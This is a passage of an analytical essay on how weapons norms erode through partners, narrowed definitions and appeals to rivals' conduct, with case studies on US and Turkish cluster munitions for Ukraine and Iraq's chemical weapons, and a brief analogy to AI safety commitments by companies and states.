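# How weapons norms erode through proxies and what that predicts for AI safety commitments

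## Weapons norms, AI commitments and three indirect routes

A weapons norm is a shared expectation that states and armed groups will not use, make or transfer a particular weapon, whether or not a treaty forbids it. Such norms cover poison gas, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. A government can evade a norm without publicly rejecting it. It can arm or protect someone else who uses the weapon, interpret a word in the rule to exclude what it wants to build or sell, or answer critics by saying that an enemy moved first. If enough governments do this and the others stop minding, the norm weakens even though nobody has renounced it.

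Governments have signed declarations about AI in their armed forces, and AI companies have published policies on dangerous capabilities and on what customers may do with their models. Breaking most of these promises carries no legal penalty. Weapons norms have a much longer record of pressure and failure, but it is an open question whether that record helps predict how AI promises will hold up.

### Norms, treaties and states that never signed

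A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it, called state parties. A norm is looser, and *The Politics of International Norms* by Stimmer notes that political scientists commonly define it as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Stimmer also separates norms from rules, because a rule can be written into a legal text without having the "normative pull" that makes anyone feel they ought to follow it.

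Cluster munitions show how law and norms can therefore diverge. These weapons are containers that scatter ten to several hundred bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and stay in the ground, where they can kill a farmer decades later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, forbids its parties to develop, produce, acquire, transfer or use them. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined. In July 2023, the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer discussed the decision in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Black and White* (2023), where Rosert said it was legally unambiguous that the United States could deliver the weapons and Ukraine could accept them. A treaty's rules can bind states that never joined if they become customary international law, meaning a practice that states follow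 because they believe the law requires it. Rosert judged that the convention's rules had not become customary law.

The decision still caused a row, and President Biden called it "difficult". Rosert explains that social expectations can be narrower than the law, so people overlook some offences, or broader, so a legal act can cause outrage. Years of campaigning had stigmatised the weapon, and the American government acknowledged the stigma although it had never accepted the legal duty. Displeasure from allies is one of the ordinary ways a norm affects a state that never agreed to it, so the norm may have had an effect even if Biden was only being polite to allies who had signed.

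Human Rights Watch (2023) gave a campaigner's account of the same mechanism. In the first month of Russia's full-scale invasion, fifteen state parties, the NATO secretary-general, the UN human rights chief and the European Union condemned cluster munition attacks in a war between two non-members. Human Rights Watch also thought that political pressure from the convention had so far deterred Ukraine's allies from sending the weapon. It published that assessment on 29 June 2023. Within a fortnight the United States decided to send cluster munitions, so the pressure had made the transfer awkward but did not prevent it.

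The record on landmines is longer. The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it still needed the weapon on the Korean peninsula. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it still refrained from using banned mines except in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones, spent more on humanitarian demining than any other country, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Some of this restraint may have been easy, because an army that fights mostly abroad and on the move has limited use for mines. But lack of need doesn't explain why successive presidents wrote policies restricting a weapon they were free to use, or why the Biden administration described its 2024 transfers as a "limited exception". In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the restrictive policy with a memo. No treaty procedure stood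 in the way, which is the practical weakness of a norm that a state observes without signing a treaty.

### How to recognise erosion

Norm erosion is a lasting decline in how much actors follow a norm, feel obliged to justify departures from it, or condemn violators. Analysts need to track all three measures because any one can mislead on its own.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), there have been no confirmed cases of a state party using cluster munitions since the convention was adopted. But five states outside the convention, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, used them in the year to mid-2026. The treaty looks excellent if we count only its members' conduct, even though the weapon is still in regular use.

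Counting violations can also mislead because a norm can survive being violated. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that if the United States violates the ban on torture but defends its conduct as a valid exception, or if other states condemn it, the episode may even strengthen the ban. On their account, a norm is stable as long as compliance stays comparatively high and the actors it applies to still call violations violations. It erodes when violations become widespread and people no longer call them that.

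That makes the justifications part of the evidence. A government that explains itself concedes that it owes an explanation. The content of the explanation also matters, because disputing whether a norm covers a particular case weakens the norm less than denying that it should be obeyed. Justifications are still hard to interpret, because a government can affirm a norm while narrowing it. *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (Dixon, 2017) identifies a form of resistance in which a state uses the norm's own content to answer its accusers, without rejecting the norm or the charge outright.

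Where no court decides what a rule means, whether a new interpretation is accepted depends on how others react. Stimmer quotes Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, who told a British inquiry that international law has no supreme court. He said that some legal opinions held the invasion lawful, others held it unlawful, and no "apex arbiter" could settle the matter. A state that wants its interpretation to become a precedent needs wide public approval or, under certain conditions, at least silence. Governments that dislike the interpretation therefore have a reason to object publicly, even when they cannot change what has already happened.

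Some scholars think claims of norm erosion are exaggerated. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examined four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the one requiring states to declare war. They found that each norm had become obsolete, been replaced or been modified, rather than died. They argue that norms are supported by the larger structures of rules they belong to, that compliance fluctuates, and that a norm can survive a great deal of non-compliance and reappear later in altered form.

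This is a useful reminder that a violation doesn't always kill a norm, but it sets a low bar for survival. Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead when it ceases "to exist in any form". By that definition, a ban on torture survives even if torture is redefined much more narrowly, though the ban then does little for prisoners whose treatment falls outside the new definition. Erosion, meaning a lasting loss of strength, can be serious long before a norm dies. Researchers also haven't agreed on a single way to measure it. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, finds that scholars measure a norm's legal standing and institutions, compliance with it, and agreement around it, and often reach competing conclusions as a result. A claim that a norm has eroded is hard to assess unless its author says which of these fell and for how long.

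### Evasion: keeping the letter, defeating the purpose

Compliance can also look better than it is. The political scientist Zoltán Búzás developed a theory of this in *Evading international law* (2017), which defines evasion as intentional compliance with the letter of the law that violates its purpose, in order to minimise an inconvenient obligation in an arguably legal way. He calls it a false positive because it looks like genuine compliance to an observer with a checklist, but can have the same effect as a violation.

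Suppose a treaty bans mines that explode when stepped on, and its drafters wanted to protect people who walk across old battlefields. A state that then fields mines with tripwires complies with the treaty's wording, but those people are no safer. Suppose instead that the drafters had deliberately exempted mines that a soldier sets off remotely, reasoning that the soldier can see who is there. A state that fields those mines is using flexibility the drafters intended.

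Búzás (2018), in *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, traces the gap between a law's letter and its purpose to drafting. Turning a broad social norm into law means putting it into particular words, which never match it exactly, so some conduct is legal but still inappropriate by the standard the law was meant to express. On this theory, states exploit the gap when they face pressure from some groups, at home or abroad, to violate the norm and from others to comply, because evasion gives both sides something. The article's human rights cases are France's expulsion of Roma immigrants and the segregation of Roma children in Czech schools. Búzás argues that both states violated the norm of racial equality while technically complying with the law.

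The theory implies that governments evade a weapons norm when an army or an ally wants the weapon badly but voters, courts or other allies would punish its open use. A government under pressure only to comply will probably comply, and one under no pressure to comply can use the weapon openly. Evasion is therefore a mildly good sign for a norm, since it means that somebody still thought the norm worth evading. But Búzás warns that legality can hinder accountability. The accused government can argue that it acted legally, so its critics must argue about its purposes, which are harder to prove than facts.

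Intent is even harder to judge. Stimmer points out that no drafter can foresee every case (the main covenant on civil and political rights predates the internet) and that negotiators often need some vagueness to reach agreement. A government that reads an old rule in a new way may therefore be trying in good faith to answer a question the text left open. Outsiders have some evidence of bad faith if the new reading appeared only when the government had something to sell. A government that rejects the same reading when a rival offers it probably does not believe it.

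### The three indirect routes

An indirect route is a way of weakening a norm without openly breaking or rejecting it.

In the partner route, a partner does what its supporter has promised not to do or would be blamed for doing. The partner may be a state, an armed group, a contractor or a customer. The supporter can supply the means, or shield the partner afterwards by denying the facts, obscuring them or blocking a response.

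On the definition route, the actor performs the act itself but defines a term in the rule narrowly and claims that the rule therefore does not cover the act. Of the three routes, this is the closest to evasion in Búzás's sense, because the claim depends on the rule's wording.

An actor that points to others argues that an adversary or competitor has already abandoned restraint, or is about to, and that holding back alone would be foolish or dangerous. It doesn't dispute the norm's wording or hide behind a partner, and often it isn't evading the norm. It may admit that it is departing from the norm and argue that the norm's conditions no longer hold, which can be a sincere argument and sometimes a good one.

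These routes overlap in practice. A government can supply a weapon to a partner and also say that the enemy used it first. The routes also differ in their relation to law. A state cannot evade a treaty it never joined, because it has no legal obligations under it, but its conduct can still weaken the norm that the treaty expresses.

Open violation and lawful withdrawal both differ from the indirect routes. When a state party fires a banned weapon and leaves no doubt about it, other states can call it a violation without first settling who was responsible or what a word means. States can also leave a treaty lawfully. Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions convention became final in March 2025, the first by any member. In December 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their departure from the Mine Ban Treaty, with Finland and Poland due to follow early in 2026. These withdrawals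 may have weakened the norms, but the governments gave formal notice and waited the required six months instead of claiming to comply while undermining the treaties.

These categories can overlap. The states leaving the Mine Ban Treaty cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so a lawful withdrawal can come with a justification based on another state's conduct. The withdrawal and the justification need separate treatment because the withdrawal ends one state's obligation, while the justification, if other states accept it, can weaken everyone's. Ukraine could not withdraw, because the treaty allows withdrawal only to countries not engaged in armed conflict. In July 2025 it told the other parties that it had decided to "suspend" the treaty's operation. Abramson reports that they rejected this at their December meeting and affirmed that the treaty permits no suspension. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's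 test, their refusal to accept the new label is a sign that the norm is healthy, although it did not put Ukraine back under the treaty in practice.

### Why a partner helps

A small calculation shows what a partner is worth to an actor that would like to use a weapon and fears the consequences. All the numbers are illustrative. Let B be the benefit of use, p the chance that others detect it, a the share of the blame that lands on the actor, and S the cost of bearing the full blame, in sanctions, lost support or whatever else. The actor refrains when

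B < p × a × S.

Take B = 3, S = 10 and p = 0.9. If the actor uses the weapon itself, it receives nearly all the blame, say a = 0.9, and its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, far more than 3, so it refrains. If a partner uses the weapon and only a fifth of the blame reaches the supporter, the supporter's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, so it gains by acting. The weapon's use is just as likely to be detected in both cases. With these figures, the supporter gains only if a is below 1/3, which means the partner has to absorb more than two thirds of the blame.

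Experimental evidence is mixed on how much blame partners absorb. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher ran laboratory experiments in which people could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one or delegate the choice to someone else, while others could punish. Delegation shifted responsibility effectively, and the prospect of shifting it was a strong motive to delegate. Delegation seems to shift less blame in international politics. Williamson (2024) presented Americans, in experiments on three surveys, with hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, and found that the use of proxies only modestly reduced the blame that fell on the foreign governments, though it also limited demands for retaliation. One plausible reason for the difference is that proxies often have visibly close ties to their sponsors, whereas the delegate in the laboratory made the choice.

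A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 therefore looks like a generous assumption. If a falls only to 0.7, the cost is 6.3 and an actor with B = 3 still refrains. Modest shifts matter most to actors who were already close to acting. An actor with B = 7 would refrain from direct use, where the cost is 8.1, but would act through a partner, where it is 6.3. Small advantages also multiply. A partner that halves the blame and lowers the chance of detection to 0.5 leaves a cost of 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, which is again low enough for an actor with B = 3 to go ahead.

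Trying to hide can also backfire. Risse and Rosendorf, in *Foreign Policy and Democratic Accountability*, set out two opposite expectations for democratic governments that hand unpopular foreign policy actions to private actors. Such governments may escape blame because they did not act directly, or citizens may penalise them for trying to escape accountability. In the formula, that penalty would push a or S back up. Williamson's respondents were also judging hostile governments, and people may well be kinder to their own government or to an ally.

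The other routes lower S. The actor takes full responsibility for the act but persuades its audience that the rule doesn't cover its weapon, or that the enemy left it no choice. With p and a both at 0.9, S has to fall from 10 to below about 3.7 before direct use is worthwhile. The formula treats S as fixed, but in reality each episode that passes without much protest can erode the norm by lowering S for the next actor, who may then need neither a partner nor a clever definition.

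The formula leaves out governments that refrain mainly because they think a weapon is wrong, or because their officers think it useless, rather than because they fear blame. It also doesn't account for how B usually changes when a supporter acts through a partner, who may use the weapon in places or against people the supporter would never have chosen.

### AI commitments as an analogy

Two kinds of AI commitments can be compared with weapons norms. The first is declarations by states on military AI and autonomy, including how much control people must keep when weapons select and attack targets. The United States launched a prominent one in February 2023. The second is promises by companies. Some concern safety, mainly frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Others are use restrictions, which are a supplier's contractual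 or published limits on what customers may do with its AI, for instance in surveillance or weapons.

A treaty, a political declaration and a company promise differ in how binding they are and how easily they can be dropped. A state party that breaks a treaty breaks the law, and leaving usually takes notice and time. A government that endorses a political declaration takes on no legal duty and can let the commitment lapse by saying nothing more about it. A company can generally rewrite its safety policy without anyone else's agreement. A use restriction in a contract binds the customer, but the supplier who wrote it can usually waive it.

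Applying the weapons record to these promises is an analogy that needs testing against documented AI cases. Some of the same routes may be open to companies. A company can let a customer do what it would be blamed for doing itself, read its own terms narrowly, or point to a rival's conduct. But evasion presupposes a rule that the evader cannot change. A company that can edit its own policy has less reason to evade it, unless editing it would attract more blame than quietly reinterpreting it. There may also be less of a norm to erode. The stigma on cluster munitions grew out of decades of visible injuries and a long campaign, whereas a safety policy that one company published recently may not yet rest on any shared expectation. If it doesn't, a company that abandons it has broken a promise but has not eroded a norm. Norm erosion requires that a shared expectation already existed, and that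 other companies then follow or the people who used to object stop objecting.

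## Supplying partners with contested weapons: cluster munitions for Ukraine

Senior American officials have said that the United States last used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003. Twenty years later it began giving them to Ukraine, whose army fired them at Russian forces. This was the most open way to supply a partner, because Washington announced most of the deliveries and never hid where the shells came from. The transfers broke no treaty binding either country. Whether they weakened the norm is a separate question, as is the conduct of the members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, one of which had the weapons on its territory.

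### Bomblets and duds

The first cluster shells the United States sent were dual-purpose improved conventional munitions (DPICM). The shell opens in the air and scatters bomblets, 88 in the older M483A1 and 72 or 76 in the longer-range M864. Each bomblet carries a shaped charge that can pierce armour and also throws out fragments that kill people nearby. Bomblets fall all along a trench, while an ordinary shell has to land inside it to kill the soldiers there. Moczydłowski's *Tipping A Broken Scale*, a legal defence of the transfers, cites American data from Vietnam showing that it took 13.6 ordinary shells, but only 1.7 cluster shells, to kill one enemy soldier. Howitzer barrels wear out after about 1,800 rounds, so an army that needs fewer shells can also use its guns for longer.

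A bomblet can fail to explode because it lands in mud, catches in a tree or has a fuze that has decayed with age. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists have often reported 10% to 30%. Part of that gap may be because battlefields are wetter and more wooded than test ranges. An M483A1 shell leaves about two live bomblets on the ground at a 2% failure rate and about 26 at 30%.

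The International Committee of the Red Cross estimates that American bombing in the 1960s and 1970s left 9 to 27 million unexploded submunitions in Laos, and that they have since caused more than 10,000 civilian casualties. Duds also endanger the army that fired them. Moczydłowski quotes a finding that unexploded NATO submunitions killed more NATO troops after the Kosovo war than Serb forces had killed during it.

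### What the convention forbids and allows

Article 1 of the 2008 convention requires each state party "never under any circumstances" to stockpile cluster munitions or transfer them, even indirectly, among other things. It also forbids states parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what the treaty bans. This clause is aimed at states that act through partners, and the phrase "under any circumstances" leaves no exception for self-defence.

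Article 21 obliges state parties to promote the convention's norms to non-members and to do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions. But it also lets state parties take part in military cooperation and operations with non-members that might do things the convention forbids. A state party still may not produce, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions itself, or expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

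The drafters included the permission deliberately. The United States stayed out of the negotiations, but the Congressional Research Service records that American officials feared early drafts would seriously disrupt NATO operations. An opinion article, Responsible Statecraft's *US sending cluster munitions to Ukraine via Germany*, describes leaked State Department cables in which Washington tried to influence its allies on this point. A state party that fights alongside American forces is therefore using intended flexibility rather than evading the convention in Búzás's sense. However, the convention also forbids assistance, and it doesn't draw an exact line between assistance and permitted cooperation.

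### The one per cent rule and its waiver

Since 2009, annual US spending acts have barred the export of cluster munitions unless no more than 1% of their submunitions remain unexploded across the range of conditions in which an army would use them. The recipient must also agree to fire them only at clearly defined military targets and away from civilians.

In 2008 the Pentagon had adopted much the same threshold for American forces, which commanders could not waive after 2018. In November 2017, about a year before that deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan reversed the policy. Commanders could now use the older stocks in extreme situations, but the export rule remained in place.

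The shells for Ukraine failed that test by the government's own figures. On 7 July 2023 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, put their dud rate at less than 2.35%, citing five tests between 1998 and 2020. The administration therefore used section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president provide aid regardless of other laws after deciding that it is "important to the security interests of the United States". The waiver covered up to $122 million of an $800 million aid package, and the administration told Congress that the law would otherwise have prohibited the transfer.

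It matters for judging erosion that the administration openly asked for an exception, with conditions, rather than claiming that a 2.35% dud rate was close enough to 1% or that a DPICM was not a cluster munition. Ukraine promised in writing not to use the shells in urban areas where civilians live. Its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, also publicly pledged that Ukraine would fire them only on Ukrainian territory, record where they fell, clear those areas first after the war, and report to its partners.

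The exception then became routine. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in July 2023 that the deliveries would continue until American factories made enough ordinary shells, which might take "months". Sixteen months later the State Department was still sending Congress new waiver notices. The administration was also less open about some later transfers than about the first. In September 2023 the Pentagon announced a package that included DPICM shells but didn't mention that it also contained ATACMS, ballistic missiles with a cluster warhead. A White House spokesperson confirmed the missile delivery on 17 October, after Ukraine had reportedly used the missiles to destroy nine Russian helicopters.

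*Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigns against the weapon, counts at least seven announced American transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. The United States never published the quantities. The total may be higher, because the State Department notified Congress in November 2024 of two more planned transfers, worth up to $76 million and $35 million, but the notices don't prove that the weapons were delivered.

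Reuters' *US congressional Democrats raise concerns on cluster bombs for Ukraine* (2023) reported that Senator Tim Kaine and Representative Barbara Lee had voiced concern within two days of the announcement. The following week, the House rejected a ban on the transfers by 276 votes to 147.

### Transit through Germany

Germany joined the convention early, destroyed its own stockpile by 2015 and held the convention's presidency in 2017. When the United States announced the first transfer, Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock said Germany opposed sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, but the German president said Germany should not "block" the Americans.

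In July 2024 the German broadcaster ARD reported that some of the shells had travelled across Germany and Poland to Ukraine from a US Army depot in Miesau, in Rhineland-Palatinate. A US Army spokesperson confirmed to ARD in writing that the army stored M864 and M483A1 shells at the depot. Germany's defence minister and other officials said they could not confirm that the munitions were there and knew nothing of any transit. But the spokesperson told ARD that the German armed forces receive documents listing the contents of shipments from Miesau.

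Germany's answer, as Responsible Statecraft reports it, covered what officials knew but did not interpret the treaty. Germany still has a possible legal defence. Responsible Statecraft reads the agreement governing American troops in Germany as placing their munitions outside German jurisdiction and control. The convention also defines a transfer as involving a change of title and control as well as physical movement across a border. On that reading, Germany transferred nothing, because the shells remained American the whole time they were on German territory.

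At least 35 state parties disagree and regard both transit and foreign stockpiling as prohibited. The ban on assistance supports their view, because a government that lets banned weapons travel its roads to a war has plausibly assisted in the transfer, whoever owns them. A claim of ignorance is therefore useful, since it is hard to accuse a government of deliberately assisting an act it knew nothing about. Germany had alternatives. The United States removed its cluster munitions from bases in Norway and Britain in 2010, which suggests that an ally can host American troops without these weapons.

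Germany is the clearest example of the partner route in this case because, unlike the United States, it had a treaty commitment to avoid. If ARD's account is right, the United States moved the weapons across German territory while the German government publicly opposed the policy.

### Türkiye's request to pass on old stocks

In August 2026 another supplier, Türkiye, asked for American permission to pass on to Ukraine cluster munitions it had bought from the United States or built under American licence. The State Department delivered two notices to Congress on 3 August. The larger one, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), covers 12 rocket launchers, 2,524 M26 rockets and 47,000 M509A1 artillery shells, and the other covers 70 M39 ATACMS missiles. The larger notice lists $255.9 million as the original cost of the launchers, rockets and shells. Press reports commonly describe the transfer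 as a $256 million deal, but that figure isn't the price Ukraine would pay, and it excludes another $28 million for the missiles.

At the convention's 2023 meeting, Türkiye's diplomats declared that it had not used, produced, imported or transferred cluster munitions since 2005 and did not intend to, and they repeated this in September 2024. bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show* points out that these statements created no treaty obligation, because Türkiye never joined the convention. They were a voluntary commitment, and the request contradicts it. In January 2023 *Foreign Policy* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Türkiye had already sent Ukraine cluster shells, but Türkiye and Ukraine's ambassador denied it. Photographs published that August showed Turkish-made shells in Ukrainian hands, although import records listed a Romanian state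 trading company as the shipper of Turkish-made ammunition.

The public may have learned of the 2026 request by mistake. *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* (Nazli, 2026) cites a report in the Turkish newspaper *Cumhuriyet* that sellers often split sensitive deals into batches small enough to avoid notifying Congress, with Washington's tacit approval. The batches in this deal were reportedly too large. The claim rests on unnamed sources, but if it is right, Congress's public record does not reliably show how many retransfers take place.

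Congress did not block the request. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine purchases 70 ATACMS missiles from Türkiye* (2026) explained that American consent would take effect automatically after 15 days unless both chambers passed a resolution against it. The House was in recess until 31 August and the Senate until 14 September. Nazli reported on 3 September that the period had expired without formal opposition. Nazli also reported that Ukraine's ambassador in Ankara had said the previous week that negotiations were continuing. By then the United States had allowed the retransfer, but neither Ukraine nor Türkiye had announced a delivery.

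Human Rights Watch (2026) noted that the Trump administration had not said publicly whether it had waived the 1% rule for these stocks, as Biden had for his transfers. In a short published explanation, the State Department said that it had weighed political, military, economic, human rights and arms control considerations, that Türkiye wanted to clear out old equipment, and that "Ukraine already possesses munitions of the same or essentially similar type."

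That last sentence is true, and it answers the reasonable question of whether the deal would bring a new kind of weapon into the war. As a justification, it is partly circular, since one reason Ukraine has such munitions is that the United States supplied them under a series of exceptions. If possession justifies the next transfer, one exception is enough to justify all later ones. The argument is not entirely circular because Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had used cluster munitions in Donetsk in 2014, long before any American delivery.

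### Ten million submunitions

Human Rights Watch gives the number of submunitions in each weapon, so the size of the package is easy to calculate:

- 70 missiles × 950 = 66,500
- 2,524 rockets × 644 = 1,625,456
- 47,000 shells × 180 = 8,460,000

The total is 10,151,956, and artillery shells account for 83% of it. The number of duds depends almost entirely on which failure rate one accepts. The table assumes that Ukraine fires everything and that every munition opens as designed.

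| Dud rate | Origin of the rate | Duds left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Limit in American export law (Congressional Research Service) | 101,520 |
| 2.35% | Kahl's upper figure for the 155 mm shells sent in 2023 (Congressional Research Service) | 238,571 |
| 5% | Upper dud rate of a rocket warhead the US Army stopped buying in 2008 (Congressional Research Service) | 507,598 |
| 14% | Highest claim for DPICM shells that Rosert mentions (Völkerrechtsblog) | 1,421,274 |
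| 30% | Upper end of what clearance specialists often report (Congressional Research Service) | 3,045,587 |

The dud rates in the first two rows are probably too low for this stock. Kahl described 155 mm shells from American depots. Most of the Turkish submunitions are in 203 mm shells that the United States retired in 1994, and Human Rights Watch describes the munitions as more than 30 years old. At a 10% dud rate, the package would leave about as many duds as the almost one million left by Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon.

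Ukraine was already contaminated by cluster munitions. Kahl, who was defending the American transfer, estimated that Russia had probably fired tens of millions of submunitions in the first year of the invasion. Even if the total was only 20 million, the Turkish package would hold about half that number.

### The case for supplying them

Russia used cluster munitions from the first day of its full-scale invasion. On 24 February 2022, according to Human Rights Watch, a Russian missile with a cluster warhead struck outside a hospital in Vuhledar, killing four civilians and wounding ten. Within five weeks, the UN human rights chief cited credible reports of at least two dozen Russian cluster attacks in populated areas. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) found extensive Russian use continuing into 2026. Reports of use by both sides go back to 2014, though the claim that Russia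 "started it" holds for the full-scale war.

The argument from consent is stronger. Ukraine asked for the shells, promised to fire them on its own land, and will have to live with the duds. Sullivan argued that a government defending its own citizens has every incentive to limit the danger to them. In the Völkerrechtsblog interview, Frank Sauer said that a country fighting for survival had weighed the risk and that he found its choice "very, very hard to argue with". The people who may find the bomblets decades from now did not consent, but no one has a better claim to decide for them than their own government. The argument is weaker if the weapons land outside Ukraine. The Cluster Munition Coalition noted reports, which it could not verify, that Ukrainian forces had used cluster munitions inside Russia.

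Refusing would also have had drawbacks, because Ukraine was short of ordinary shells in 2023 and its allies couldn't make enough. Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* adds that blocking the Turkish deal would limit only Ukraine's supply, because Ukraine, unlike Russia, depends on partners who can refuse. Humanitarian pressure then restricts Ukraine, whose partners respond to it, more than Russia.

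Moczydłowski argues that the convention was never aimed at nations fighting in self-defence. This is hard to reconcile with the convention's wording, "never under any circumstances". Nearly every government at war says it is defending itself, so a ban with that exception would constrain very few of them.

The objection to the transfers does not depend on the law, because a powerful non-member can change what others expect. The United States had helped to sustain the norm by limiting exports of a weapon it was free to sell. Once it repeatedly supplied that weapon to a sympathetic partner, every other government could see that a good enough cause permits cluster munitions. Elvira Rosert, in the same interview, expected the reverse. She saw an application dispute, an argument over whether the norm covers a particular case, rather than an attack on the norm's validity. She thought that treating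 the weapon as a last resort might even strengthen the stigma. She called this an educated guess, and it can be partly checked against later events.

### What happened to the norm

Her guess fitted the American justifications of 2023 better than it fits later American conduct. The Biden administration offered dud rates, written assurances and a stated end point. The 2026 notice has only one sentence about considerations and one about what Ukraine already has, though a form letter to Congress would be less detailed than a White House briefing anyway. The UN vote is harder to reconcile with her guess. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the 2026 Monitor, reports that in December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the yearly General Assembly resolution supporting the convention. Only Russia also voted against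 it, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 that are not members of the convention. The American vote comes close to a validity dispute, but a change of president explains it at least as well as the Ukraine transfers do.

Production has grown as well. The 2025 Monitor found evidence of new production in Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea. Mines Action Canada (2026), announcing the next edition, listed nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. None is a state party. Some of the increase may reflect better evidence rather than new factories, but Israel clearly reversed course. It announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, then resumed production under a three-year contract, signed in September 2025, to supply the US Department of Defense. The United States had previously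 spent years restricting its own exports of the weapons.

Recorded cluster munition casualties worldwide rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, and at least 927 of those in 2025 were in Ukraine. The totals don't separate victims of Russian munitions from victims of Ukrainian or American ones, so they can't be used to measure the effect of the transfers.

Lithuania's withdrawal has damaged the treaty most directly. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, a year after the first American shipment, but the reasons Lithuania gave concerned Russia. It wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools", and its defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would refuse to use. Its neighbours Estonia, Latvia and Poland had never joined the treaty. The American example may have made leaving less embarrassing, but Lithuania's stated reasons would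 have been the same without it. The Congressional Research Service had suggested that other NATO members might leave so they could send Ukraine their stocks. None had done so by September 2026, and Vanuatu's accession brought membership back to 112.

Other governments reacted more sharply to Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty than to the American transfers. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries formally condemned the withdrawal. More than two dozen leaders expressed concern about the American decision in 2023, but Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan either supported it or avoided criticising it. Lithuania had used a procedure the treaty provides, and its withdrawal did not itself leave any bomblets in the ground. Lithuania was also much easier to criticise than the United States, which was Ukraine's main supplier during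 the Russian invasion.

Protests against cluster munition transfers are poor evidence of a healthy norm when governments are objecting to an enemy's supplies. North Korea condemned the American plan in 2023, but in 2025 its own cluster munitions were found in Ukraine, where Russia had used them. Russia, which has fired more of these weapons at Ukraine than anyone else, warned in August 2026 that the Turkish deal would do "serious harm" to its relations with Washington and Ankara, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia demands answers from US, Turkey over cluster bombs for Ukraine*. Restraint by states outside the treaty is better evidence. The 2025 Monitor recorded no reports of cluster munition use in the recent conflicts in Sudan and Yemen, neither of which has joined.

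The record of the treaty's members is still strong. The 2026 Monitor found no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state party. Someone used cluster munitions in the north of Mali, a state party, in May 2026, but investigators have not established who. The finding on transfers holds only if American shells crossing Germany do not count as a German transfer. The Turkish package may raise the same problem, because the State Department's notice lists a Bulgarian company, VTIC International, among the intermediaries, and Bulgaria is a state party. The convention requires members to prevent and punish prohibited activity by anyone under their jurisdiction, so Bulgaria would have to explain why a company that helps move 47,000 cluster shells is not assisting in a transfer.

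## Shielding a partner's violations: Iraq's chemical weapons in the 1980s

The United States publicly announced and defended its decision to arm Ukraine with cluster munitions. Outside governments were far quieter about helping Iraq during its 1980–1988 war with Iran. Iraq made its own poison gas and dropped it from its own aircraft, but it got chemicals, equipment, and intelligence about Iranian troops from abroad, and foreign diplomats were willing to keep its name out of UN texts. The United States, whose records are the most open, condemned chemical weapons in public and feared that Iran would win.

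### What the Geneva Protocol left out

The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids its parties to use poison gas or bacteriological methods in war. As Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, parties could still develop, make and stockpile the weapons. The Protocol bound them only towards each other, like a contract, so if one party used gas, its enemy could respond in kind. Many governments explicitly reserved that right when they joined. The Protocol also did not protect insurgents, colonies or states that had not signed.

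The Protocol also did not mention helping someone else use gas. A government that let its firms sell Iraq the ingredients, or told Iraq where Iranian troops were massing, did not violate its text.

Iraq's own position was much worse. A 2013 press investigation claimed that Iraq had never ratified the Protocol, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 612* (1988) referred to both sides' obligations under it. Iraq couldn't plausibly plead retaliation either. American forces captured millions of pages of Iraqi records after the 2003 invasion, and the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* reports that the relevant files contain no claim that Iran used chemical weapons first. The Protocol was a contract between states, so it applied less clearly to Iraq's gas attacks on its own Kurdish population.

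### The attacks and the UN investigations

Iraq used some tear gas in 1982. In August 1983 it began using mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and on 17 March 1984 it used the nerve agent tabun. The CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1986) called this the first use of a nerve agent in any conventional battle. The agency estimated that Iraq used at least 100 tonnes of chemical agent during the Iranian offensives of early 1986 and caused about 8,000 casualties, including the wounded.

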